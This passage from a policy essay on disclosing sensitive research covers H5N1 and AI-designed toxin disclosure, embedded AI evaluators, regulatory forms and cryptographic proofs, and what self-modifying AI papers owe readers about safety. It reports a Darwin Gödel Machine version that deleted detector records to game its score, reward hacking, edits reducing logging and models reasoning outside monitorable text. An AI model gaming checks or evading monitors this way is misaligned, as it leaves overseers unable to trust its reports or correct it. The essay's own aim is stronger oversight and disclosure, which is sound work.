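The plan quickly ran into problems. Nobody had agreed who would qualify or who would choose. US export rules generally exempt research that scientists mean to publish, so holding back a section could end the exemption, and sending that section to a laboratory abroad might then require a license. Officials also worried that freedom-of-information requests could force agencies to release their copies. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export license before he sent his revised paper to the journal.

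In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought 22 people, mostly flu experts, to Geneva. They favored publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly because they doubted that anyone could build a workable access system quickly. In March the advisory board reversed itself after seeing revised manuscripts and new information about the risks, with the government still lacking a practical way to share the details in confidence. The board backed full publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both papers appeared within three months.

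A better-organized government might have solved the legal problems, but the number of readers would still have been a problem. Laboratories testing sick birds in many countries could have used the list of mutations to spot a dangerous strain. As a made-up example, if each recipient had a 0.5% chance of leaking a document, the chance of a leak would be about 3% with six recipients and about 92% with 500.

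### Tiered access to AI-designed toxins

In a more recent project, researchers arranged access before publishing. In October 2025 *Science* published a study led by Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft about the software that companies making DNA to order use to compare each order with known toxins and viruses. Wittmann and colleagues used freely available AI tools to redesign 72 dangerous proteins on a computer, producing more than 70,000 variants that differed in sequence from the originals but might still work. The screening software missed many of them. The team privately warned the software's makers, most of whom improved their programs before the paper came out. The improved programs caught, on average, about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work.

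In this case, unlike with most AI designs, vendors could issue a patch. But the patch missed 3% of the variants, so the list could still be harmful, and the authors withheld the sensitive data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, holds this material in tiers, from low-risk summaries to the software that produced the variants.

Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. Biosecurity experts then judge whether the person and the purpose are legitimate, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. Microsoft funds this through an endowment to IBBIS. The terms allow IBBIS to release material that is no longer dangerous, and to hand the archive to another trusted organization if IBBIS can't continue.

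This avoids the worst feature of the type H toxin case, in which Stephen Arnon personally turned down requests from other botulinum specialists. Wittmann and colleagues don't choose which of their rivals can check their work. And because Microsoft has already given the endowment, it can't threaten to cut next year's funding if it dislikes a decision.

The arrangement would be harder to apply to an AI design. IBBIS mainly has to keep out people who intend harm. An AI lab also wants to keep out competitors with lawful aims, and many of the people best able to check a new design work for a competitor or might next year. A confidentiality agreement can stop them from sharing a file, but it can hardly stop them from using what they learned to improve their own ideas.

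### Embedded evaluators

AI companies have therefore tried bringing a few outsiders to the material instead. An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor with access to a developer's internal systems and documents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access." According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have company equipment, desks and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. This lets them study how the company trains its models and whether its safeguards work, instead of only testing a finished model.

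The most detailed account of the terms is 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, an article in a Japanese newspaper. Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers:

- In the first tier, Anthropic decides what an evaluator needs for a narrow investigation, and the evaluator needs its approval to publish.
- In the second, evaluators see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can demand the removal of certain kinds of information, and the evaluators can say whether they think the removal was justified.
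- In the third, evaluators have the same publication rights as in the second, with access close to an employee's. METR is the only organization in this tier.

To keep evaluators independent, Anthropic requires that they hold no shares in the company they assess and don't depend on it financially or operationally. The six also have to keep their work secret from the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

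Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in categories set beforehand, such as customer data and legally privileged material, and it has the final say on whether a passage belongs in one of them. According to the terms quoted by Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, METR can publicly describe the redactions and say whether it considers them justified, provided it doesn't reveal what they cover. METR can also tell the public what access it received.

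For anyone who publishes a partial design, the most important exclusion is architecture. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic doesn't share its models' architecture with the evaluators by default. The company explains that architecture carries a high risk of leaking because evaluators, like bank examiners, also work with its competitors, and that it usually has little bearing on risk. Staff can share it if they think it is relevant and get explicit internal approval. Сизов lists architecture among the categories that Anthropic can redact, so METR might be allowed to see a design and still be unable to describe it.

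The explanation is reasonable for a conventional model, because an evaluator who wants to know whether a model will sabotage its users' work can learn more from its behavior and training than from its number of layers. The explanation is weaker when the design creates the risk. If a company built a model that reasoned in "neuralese" instead of readable text, this architectural choice would undermine any monitoring that relied on reading the model's thoughts. Disclosing the choice would require the company's approval, even though it would be the fact most likely to embarrass the company.

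#### What access has changed so far

Some evidence suggests that reviewers judge risks differently after seeing withheld material. On October 20 METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's August Risk Report. METR had started the review under older terms, which let Anthropic block it or cut any part of it. Anthropic did neither. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, not because the safeguards were strong. The unredacted report included examples of worrying behavior and of how the monitoring had responded. After reading them, METR thought that two ways in which models could sabotage safety research were riskier than the public text suggested, and that the monitoring was weaker. It recommended that Anthropic publish four of the redacted items.

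SecureBio, which studies biological risks, also reviewed an earlier report for Anthropic. Anthropic gave it the unredacted text and 110 pages of extra material, then answered more than 70 questions over two months. An outsider with only the public version could not have asked most of them. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic's assessment of what the company's model added to the danger from chemical and biological weapons.

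The terms announced in October would not have applied to METR's November study of AI-driven acceleration either. Anthropic had a broader right to redact for that study, although METR could say whether the company had redacted anything and whether any findings depended on the missing text. The narrower categories in the October terms might have left readers with more of the evidence. But Anthropic decides what falls into those categories, so their effect won't be clear until METR publishes findings under the new terms that are awkward for the company.

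#### Leaks and costs

A small team is easier to protect than a worldwide list of laboratories, but it is also an attractive target because it may hold several companies' secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name.

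A lab that shares a design with an outside organization has to trust that organization's computer security as well as its staff. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had left exposed by mistake, but failed. METR believes no sensitive information got out in either incident, but it called both near-misses and spent more on security.

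Evaluators are expensive mainly because there are so few of them. The November study took about six person-months to answer one question about one company. Anthropic's only contribution toward the cost was free use of its models, which Bot Mutiny reports was mostly for data analysis. Anthropic and METR have discussed letting METR pay for some of the embedded work.

Accenture, a consulting company, is also evaluating Anthropic's models, and Anthropic pays it directly. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from governments or a fund with many contributors, but neither kind of funding exists yet. It has set itself a deadline of December 15 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators.

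#### Whether the evaluators are independent

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that the whole arrangement is inadequate because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that the company can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit.

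The comparison with bank examiners is weakest on authority, because a bank can't refuse its examiners, while Anthropic lets METR in by choice. Voluntary access affected the report on four companies that METR prepared in early 2026. Any of the companies could have withdrawn partway through, and METR let them remove anything that was not public. It mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing text highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR did keep control of the conclusions, and it showed the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to ask for approval.

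Companies can also refuse outside testing. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. METR staff were working inside the company that same month. A company that can choose its examiners may choose well, but outsiders cannot see which examiners it would have avoided.

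Ajeya Cotra proposes that evaluators publish their evidence. This would answer part of Gyges's objection, because a biased evaluator who shows the data is easier to catch. Cotra writes that outside scientists would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but would not have to trust their judgment on difficult scientific questions. The proposal doesn't help when the company has redacted the data.

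Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's report on the staged release of GPT-2 and is now policy chief at Hugging Face, raised a more practical problem at a conference on the day of Anthropic's announcement. According to EconoTimes, Solaiman believes that results are hard to compare when evaluators use inconsistent methods, and that repeating a test may require the model's weights. Testing an agent's model alone can also miss the effect of the software around it. If the invented lab gave the university the weights without the agent's program, it would leave out the part that most needs checking.

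### Regulators and customers

A regulator can demand information that a company hasn't offered to share. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to document them. Companies can show that they comply by following a 2025 code of practice, which includes a Model Documentation Form. The form assigns each item to one or more of three readers: the AI Office (the European Commission's regulator for these models), national authorities, and "downstream providers," the customers who build products on a model.

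| Detail | AI Office | National authorities | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the architecture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Precise figure | Range | Range |
| Key design specifications and the reasons for them | Yes | Yes | No |
| Main stages of training and key choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Computing used for training | Precise figure | Rougher figure | No |

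Companies must give customers their share of the information, but authorities receive theirs only on request. Officials must protect any trade secrets it contains.

The form is a useful model for sorting details by reader, but it requires little detail about architecture. Its example of a general description is "transformer", a term that applies to nearly every leading language model. That may be enough for a customer who wants to know whether a model will fit into a product. A company's reasons for its design choices could reveal much more, but the form requires only a general description of those too, which a company can write without explaining how anything works.

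The act also mainly concerns models that a company puts on the market. If the invented lab used its self-modifying agent only for internal research, it might not have to fill in a form for the agent. If it sold a model that the agent had helped to train, the lab's description of the training should presumably mention the agent, so an official would at least know what to ask about next.

### A parliamentary committee asks for the report

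Legislators have less technical expertise than regulators, but they decide what regulators are allowed to demand. On November 27, 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's November report. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his letter gave the company until December 4 to hand over the report or justify each redaction.

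On the last day, Anthropic refused to provide either the full report or the redacted information. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the redacted information was confidential and commercially sensitive, and could accelerate other AI developers. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," White wrote, calling this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. White gave one explanation for all the redactions, so the committee did not get the separate justifications it had asked for.

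Byrne (2026) wrote back the same day, accepting that there was a case for keeping commercially sensitive material out of print but arguing that Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by December 11 and said that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne is right that the stated reason doesn't settle whether Anthropic should give a committee of Members of Parliament a confidential copy of the evidence. Publishing the evidence might accelerate other developers, but the committee doesn't train models. To justify refusing, Anthropic would have to argue that the committee might leak its copy, or that other countries' legislatures would expect copies too.

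The first worry has a precedent. In 2018 a different Commons committee obtained internal Facebook emails that a California court had sealed, and published about 250 pages of them. Its members thought the public interest justified this. A company considering a request for a confidential copy will remember that a committee can change its mind about confidentiality, and that parliamentary privilege protects the committee from being sued.

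The two sides could reduce the risk without dropping the request. Anthropic could let a few members and a technical adviser read the report in a room without phones. METR could brief them, since the evidence was ambiguous even to the people who collected it. Or the committee could ask a government body with the right expertise to read the report and say whether it agreed. Legislators would learn less from any of these options than from a copy of the report, but considerably more than they did from White's letter.

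### Checks without disclosure

Cryptographic methods can support a claim without showing anybody the material behind it. They can replace some of the trust in people with mathematics, but each method proves something narrower than readers may assume.

| Check | What it proves | What it leaves unproved about a design |
|---|---|---|
| Dated commitment | The document existed on that date and hasn't changed | Whether its contents are true or complete |
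| Zero-knowledge proof | A hidden file satisfies one exact statement | Anything outside that statement, including whether the design is safe |
| Proof of which model produced an output | A particular model, identified by its commitment, generated this text | How the model works, or how the lab trained it |

#### Dated commitments

A *commitment* fixes the contents of a document without revealing them. An example is the hash the invented lab planned to post for its full report.

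The lab can also arrange to reveal one chapter at a time. It hashes each chapter with its own random string, then hashes the list of results and publishes only the final hash. To show a regulator chapter 3, it hands over the chapter, its string and the hashes of the other chapters. The regulator can confirm that chapter 3 belongs to the original report and learns nothing about the rest except how many chapters there are.

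But a lab could commit to a false report as easily as to a true one. It could also commit to two reports, one in which the agent behaves well and one in which it behaves badly, and later open whichever was more convenient. Posting each commitment in a public, numbered log would expose the second tactic, because readers could ask about the commitment the lab never opened.

#### Zero-knowledge proofs

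A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball that look identical to a color-blind friend. Your friend holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. You say whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same color, you could only guess, and your chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend is convinced that the colors differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

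Mathematicians can do something similar for computer programs. They turn a calculation into a large set of equations, and the prover shows that hidden numbers satisfy them all. In modern versions, a hash replaces the friend as the source of unpredictable challenges, so the proof becomes a single file that anyone can check.

Google used this method in March 2026. Its researchers had designed quantum circuits, the sequences of operations a quantum computer carries out, for breaking the type of cryptography that protects Bitcoin. They estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) could run the attack in minutes. Earlier estimates of the number of qubits needed were about 20 times higher. Publishing the circuits would have helped attackers, so Google withheld them and published a zero-knowledge proof instead.

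The proof shows that Google has a circuit within a stated size that correctly performs the central arithmetic on a large set of test inputs. It doesn't show that 500,000 physical qubits would be enough. That depends on how reliable the hardware is, which readers have to judge from the assumptions in the paper. A bug in the program that checks the circuit could also let a false claim through, but that program can be public, so readers can look for bugs themselves.

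A circuit suits this treatment because its size is an exact number and an ordinary computer can test the arithmetic. The claims people care about in an AI design can rarely be stated and checked so exactly. The invented lab could prove that a hidden model with fewer than 10 billion parameters scores 71 on a public test, but it could not prove in the same way that the score would hold on other tests, or that the test questions were missing from the training data. A statement that the agent "does not weaken the checks on itself" would first need a precise definition of weakening. Even then, a proof covering a thousand trial runs would not show what the agent would do in the next one.

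The other obstacle is the amount of computing a proof requires. In 2024 the researchers who built zkLLM reported that it could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes, while the model itself answers in seconds. Training requires vastly more calculation than answering. If a proof needed 1,000 times as much computing as the work it covered (a made-up figure), proving a $1,000 training run would cost $1 million, and proving a $1 million run would cost $1 billion. The lab could therefore demonstrate its saving only on a toy model, where the saving matters least.

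Spot checks take much less work. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that developers save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training and commit to them, so that an inspector could later repeat randomly chosen stretches. If a lab faked 5% of the stretches and an inspector repeated 50, the chance of catching at least one fake would be 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. But the inspector has to see the training code and data, so spot checks work only alongside controlled access.

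#### Proving which model produced an output

Anthropic worked in 2026 on a narrower problem, proving which model produced a given output. Such a proof would be useful when outsiders test a model through an online service. After evaluators approve one version, the company could quietly serve a different one, perhaps a cheaper copy or one with weaker safeguards. If the company had committed to the approved weights, users could detect the switch by checking the proof for each answer.

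Such a proof would show that the evaluators' findings apply to the model people use. It wouldn't show whether the findings were right, or whether a published outline described the model accurately, because a lab could commit to one design, write a paper about another and correctly prove that the first had produced every answer.

### Comparing the routes

| Route | Whom or what readers must trust | Risk of a leak | Main cost | Who is left out |
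|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside archive | The reviewers who choose applicants | Rises with each approval | Storage and review | People without an institution to vouch for them |
| Embedded evaluators | Their judgment, and the company's cooperation | Low for each person, but serious if they know several companies' secrets | Months of scarce experts' time | Other scientists, unless they can see the evidence |
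| Regulator's form | The company's description, until somebody checks it | Fairly low | Paperwork, and skilled officials to read it | The public, and countries without such a law |
| Confidential copy for legislators | The members and their advisers | Depends on whether they keep it confidential | Little money, but expert help | Other countries' legislatures |
| Dated commitment | The lab's honesty about what it recorded | Close to none | Close to nothing | Everyone, until the lab opens it |
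| Zero-knowledge proof | The checking program, and the choice of statement | Very low | Heavy computing and specialist work | Nobody can't check it, but few can judge what it means |

Fairness is the hardest problem to fix, because controlled access works by keeping most people out. It tends to favor people who already have a reputation, a secure office and friends in the field. An unknown researcher in Jakarta may have a better idea for testing the invented lab's agent than anyone on its list. An archive can at least publish its criteria and explain its refusals, but a lab that chooses its own checkers usually does neither.

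The invented lab can combine several routes at little expense. It can commit to its full report before announcing anything. It can let the university group run the agent on the lab's own computers, where the group can change the tests but can't copy the program. It can also pay an outside body in advance to choose a second group from open applications, so that the lab doesn't pick every checker itself.

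The access agreement should leave the group free to publish without approval if a checker finds that the agent weakens the checks on itself. The lab could have two weeks to request cuts, limited to the program's code, its settings and the agent's edits. If the two disagree about a cut, the outside body should decide, because the lab has the most to lose from the result.

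## Safety facts owed about systems that modify themselves

Most people will have to judge the invented lab's agent from what the lab publishes, and some of the most useful facts about its safety would not help anyone build it. For example, OpenAI reported in the system card quoted in *astra is hard to monitor* that its GPT-6 Astra model revealed less of its misbehavior in its written reasoning than earlier models had. OpenAI could disclose this without explaining how it built the model.

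Safety facts matter most when a system modifies itself. Tests of an ordinary model stay relevant until its developer alters it, but a self-modifying system may have replaced the tested version by the time evaluators publish their results. Readers therefore need to know the limits on what the system can become, as well as how it behaved when tested. Such a system also usually changes itself to raise a score, and it may raise the score without doing what the score is supposed to measure.

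The author of a paper about such a system should tell readers:

- what the system may alter, such as its code, weights, training data or tests
- what it may not alter, and what prevents it
- what stops it, and who can do so
- how the developers isolated it
- how they measured its gains
- which failures they saw
- whether people can still follow its reasoning

The first two items are needed because companies don't agree on what counts as self-improvement. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) sorts systems by which of five things can change: weights, training data, objective, architecture and code. Ordinary training changes only the weights, while full recursive self-improvement could change all five. Leading models fall somewhere in between, since they learn partly from text and grades that models produced.

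### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Most of the facts on the list come from *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a coding agent that rewrites its own program. The agent is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber that would change its code only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the agent tries changes and tests the results.

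The experiment started with one simple agent, a version of Anthropic's Claude that could run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, a control program picked an agent from an archive, favoring those that scored well and had few descendants. The chosen agent read the logs of its own test runs, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The new version then took a coding test. It joined the archive as long as it could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent, because a weaker version sometimes led to a better one later.

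The best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test of fixing reported bugs in real software, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, its score rose from 14% to 38%, but the 38% came from the 50 exercises the researchers had used to select good agents. On all the exercises, the same agent solved 30.7%, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. The gain on the full set was therefore 16.5 percentage points instead of 24, which readers know only because the researchers reported both results.

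The agents improved the tools and routines around a language model, but they could not change the model's weights or the control program that picked parents and kept the archive. It is less clear whether they could change the tests. In their ethics statement, the researchers limit self-improvement to the agent's "own Python codebase and evaluation harnesses," meaning the programs that run the tests, but elsewhere they mention only the codebase. If the agents could edit the test programs, the scores would deserve much less trust. Readers can look for the answer in the public code, which they could not have done if the researchers had withheld it.

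Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with strict time limits and limited network access. They recorded every change so that they could trace and undo it, and they did not use the agents for real software development. They also planned to withhold from their release any component that gave an agent elevated access to a system. They list human oversight among the precautions in the abstract, but write in an appendix that the system evaluated its changes "without any human intervention." Both can be true, because people can watch a process without approving each step, but a reader of the abstract alone might assume that a person approved every change.

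The most valuable disclosure is in another appendix. In a side experiment, the researchers asked the system to fix a fault in which the language model claimed to have used a tool that it had not used, and made up the results. They scored each new version from 0 to 2. One version reached 1.67 by partly fixing the fault. Another got a perfect score after two changes by removing the records that the researchers' detector relied on. The researchers had told the agents to leave these records alone and had hidden the detector's code. Such cheating was more common when they did not hide the code.

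Anyone who saw only the scores would have chosen the version that cheated. Disclosing the cheating also gives readers a reason to suspect the main results. The best evidence against cheating in those results is that the agent developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score, although its developers had never used Polyglot to select it.

### ASI-ARCH and Anthropic's research agents

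ASI-ARCH, announced two months later, searches for new architectures for small language models. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a loop in which one part of the system proposes a design and writes its code, another trains and tests it, and a third draws lessons from the result. In 1,773 experiments, the system found 105 designs that the researchers consider better than existing ones of the same type.

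They trained five of these at a larger size. The best beat a standard design called DeltaNet by 0.97 points on average, nearly three times the advantage of Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison. The five gained an average of 0.77 points on the tests used during the search but only 0.29 on new ones, where one of them did slightly worse than DeltaNet. ASI-ARCH is a step toward AI that designs its successors, but it did not improve itself, because it did not redesign the models that ran it, which were mainly OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1.

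To protect their results, Xu and colleagues made their system stop any run whose error falls suspiciously low and discard any design whose training error is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, because such a model has probably seen the answers. They name reward hacking, or raising a score without doing the intended task, as a danger in this kind of work. But in the main text they leave out safety facts such as how often their checks caught it and how they isolated the code that the system wrote and ran. They published the whole framework and all 105 designs, so secrecy does not explain these omissions.

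Anthropic's short account of an experiment from April 2026 describes a team of Claude agents working on the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. Anthropic added that people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and that the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. These caveats make the 97% much less startling without revealing how to build the agents.

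The table shows which facts each group gave. The ASI-ARCH column covers the paper's main text, and the last column covers only Anthropic's short account.

| Fact | Darwin Gödel Machine | ASI-ARCH | Anthropic's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it may alter | Its own code; unclear whether this includes the tests | Designs of small models | Its hypotheses and experiments |
| What it may not alter | The model's weights and the control program | No explicit list | People set the problem and scoring rules |
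| What stops it | Time limits | Automatic stops for suspicious or slow runs | Not given |
| Isolation | Sandbox and limited network access | Not given | Not given |
| How they measured gains | Two tests and two simpler versions for comparison | Three model sizes and six new tests | Comparison with two researchers |
| Failures seen | One version gamed its score | Share of failed attempts, but no count of cheating | Weak transfer to full-sized models |
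| Readable reasoning | A general warning that it may decline | Not given | Not given |

More recent systems make the first two rows more important. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the Hyperagents system can edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. Live-SWE-Agent, described in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), changes its own tools while working on a task, so an evaluator who tested it beforehand would have tested a different version from the one that finished the task.

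### Whether people can follow the reasoning

None of the three groups measured whether people could follow their system's reasoning. In July 2025, about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations asked developers to keep models' written reasoning useful for monitoring.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why the ability to monitor a model's reasoning depends on its architecture. When a Transformer produces a word, information moves through its layers in one direction. The model can feed a conclusion back to the earlier layers only by writing it down and reading it again, so a long chain of reasoning has to pass through the text. A model whose architecture let it reason in its internal activations instead of text might not need to write down any of its thoughts.

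The researchers asked developers to test how well people or other models can monitor a model's reasoning, publish the results and the tests' limitations in system cards, and weigh the results when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. They also suggested that developers consider whether to go ahead with an architecture that lacks readable reasoning and, if they deploy the model, explain the decision in its system card. Explaining this decision only for deployed models would leave out a self-modifying agent that a lab uses only for its own research, so the lab should report the decision for internal systems too.

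Korbak and colleagues also warned that harmless-looking reasoning does not prove a model is safe, because the model may do some of its thinking without writing it down. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommended publishing such tests as an industry norm.

#### OpenAI's reports of a decline

In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models were bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, which would make it harder for them to hide something. In April, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of OpenAI's test data, along with code for scoring the results, in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*.

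Then OpenAI reported the decline in GPT-6 Astra. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) describes the dispute that followed. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said the model seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head." Other reports claimed that OpenAI had deliberately made the reasoning less visible to improve the model's abilities, but the company had not confirmed this. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who like Greenblatt had signed the 2025 call, warned against "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting."

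A clearer statement from OpenAI about Astra's architecture might have prevented some of the confusion. Three months later, the forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still relied on press reports that Astra was a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times before writing each word. If OpenAI had confirmed this, rivals would have learned that the design was worth trying, but the press had already told them. Or it could have said only whether the architecture let the model do more reasoning without writing it down.

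In November, OpenAI researchers including Pachocki (2026) gave a more general answer in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They studied how much models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Models that predicted text better could do more without written reasoning, and some architecture changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could give a model more control over its written reasoning. The researchers called these measures imperfect but concluded that models would become "harder to monitor" as they grew more capable.

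Government testing supports this conclusion. On December 2, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported the UK AI Security Institute's finding that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

A self-modifying system could make its own reasoning less readable without anyone choosing this. It might train its successor on its own text, or pick an architecture that reasons without writing out its steps, because either change raises its score. ASI-ARCH ranks designs by their error, their test results and another model's ratings of qualities such as elegance and novelty. Its models are too small for readable reasoning to matter much, but if a search ranked large models the same way, nothing in the ranking would favor keeping their reasoning readable.

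The decline in monitorability may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) found that developers can improve monitorability by training for it directly, even in models where it had already weakened. The paper leaves open how well the improvement survives further training, and a self-modifying system keeps training itself. A lab should therefore measure monitorability again after every major change and publish the trend.

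draganover asks all leading labs to publish, as OpenAI already has, how the length of the tasks their models can do without written reasoning changes as the models get better at predicting text. Publishing that trend need not reveal the design. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to send the AI Office a safety report by the time a model goes on the market, with five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. But as TNW points out, inputs and outputs are all that is left to examine when a model stops reasoning in text.

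Readable reasoning also helps after something goes wrong. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI should not become more capable in ways that make it harder for people to scrutinize. It cites the summer 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside companies' systems.

### Two objections

Failure reports can help rivals. Suppose the invented lab lost six weeks to a version of its agent that gamed its score. A rival that would have made the same mistake could save up to six weeks by reading about it. This is partly good for everyone, because the rival will be less likely to trust an agent that cheats. But a more reliable score also makes the rival's search for improvements more efficient.

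The lab can limit the help it gives by describing the type of failure, how often it happened, how people found it and whether they fixed it. "One version removed the records that a detector relied on" is enough for another lab to start checking its own agents. The lab can give the exact edit and the detector's code to evaluators in confidence. Keeping these confidential is also safer, because a later version of the lab's agent might read anything the lab publishes, and the Darwin Gödel Machine cheated more when it could see the code that checked it.

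A safety section can make a weak result look stronger, because readers may assume that a system needing a sandbox must be powerful, when even a poor coding agent can delete the wrong files. The problem is worse in a partial publication, where an author can call the missing details too dangerous to show and nobody can check whether they work. The evidence for the system's gains should therefore be convincing without the safety section, and the author should explain which accident each precaution was meant to prevent.

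Plain statements of a system's limits help too. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their best agent fell short of the best closed systems and that the limits of current models helped keep the work safe. They also report finding no evidence of harmful behavior, but as with OpenAI's search for misuse of GPT-2, this is reassuring only if they looked thoroughly. An author who reports finding nothing should therefore say how many of the system's changes to itself people read.

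### The invented lab's list

The lab could publish the following list, in which all the new figures are invented. It would appear alongside the redaction statement.

| Fact | What the lab tells everyone | What it keeps for evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent may alter | The code and settings that train its next version | The edits that saved the most computing |
| What it may not alter | The scoring program, test questions, logs and its own permissions, all on a machine it cannot write to | Security details of that machine |
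| What stops it | A person approves every edit before a large run, and a separate program ends any run after 12 hours | The warning signs that end a run early |
| Isolation | No internet access and no customer data | The network layout |
| How the lab measured gains | Computing needed to reach the same score as a well-tuned baseline, at three model sizes, with one test the agent never saw | The agent's program |
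| Failures seen | Of 400 edits, 9 raised the score without a real saving, and 2 of those tried to reduce logging | The 9 edits and the code that caught them |
| Readable reasoning | A monitor caught 46 of 50 planted problems in the first version and 41 in the latest | The planted problems |

The lab will probably be most reluctant to publish the last row, which shows the monitor's success rate falling from 92% to 82%. It should also say what it will do if the rate keeps falling. If it has decided to stop the agent when the monitor succeeds fewer than 40 times out of 50, readers should know that the latest version is close to that limit. The 9 bad edits are only the ones the lab found, so it should also say how many of the 400 edits people read.

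The evaluators would get the full list at the start. The lab would wait until month 4 to publish its own column, along with the outline, because the first row reveals that an agent rewrites the training code. If another company published the method before then, the lab would include the list in the emergency release.

Each list should carry a date and the agent's version number, and the lab should issue a new list whenever it changes the rules. If the lab decides to let the agent edit the scoring program, it should announce this beforehand, because later scores would not be comparable with those already published.
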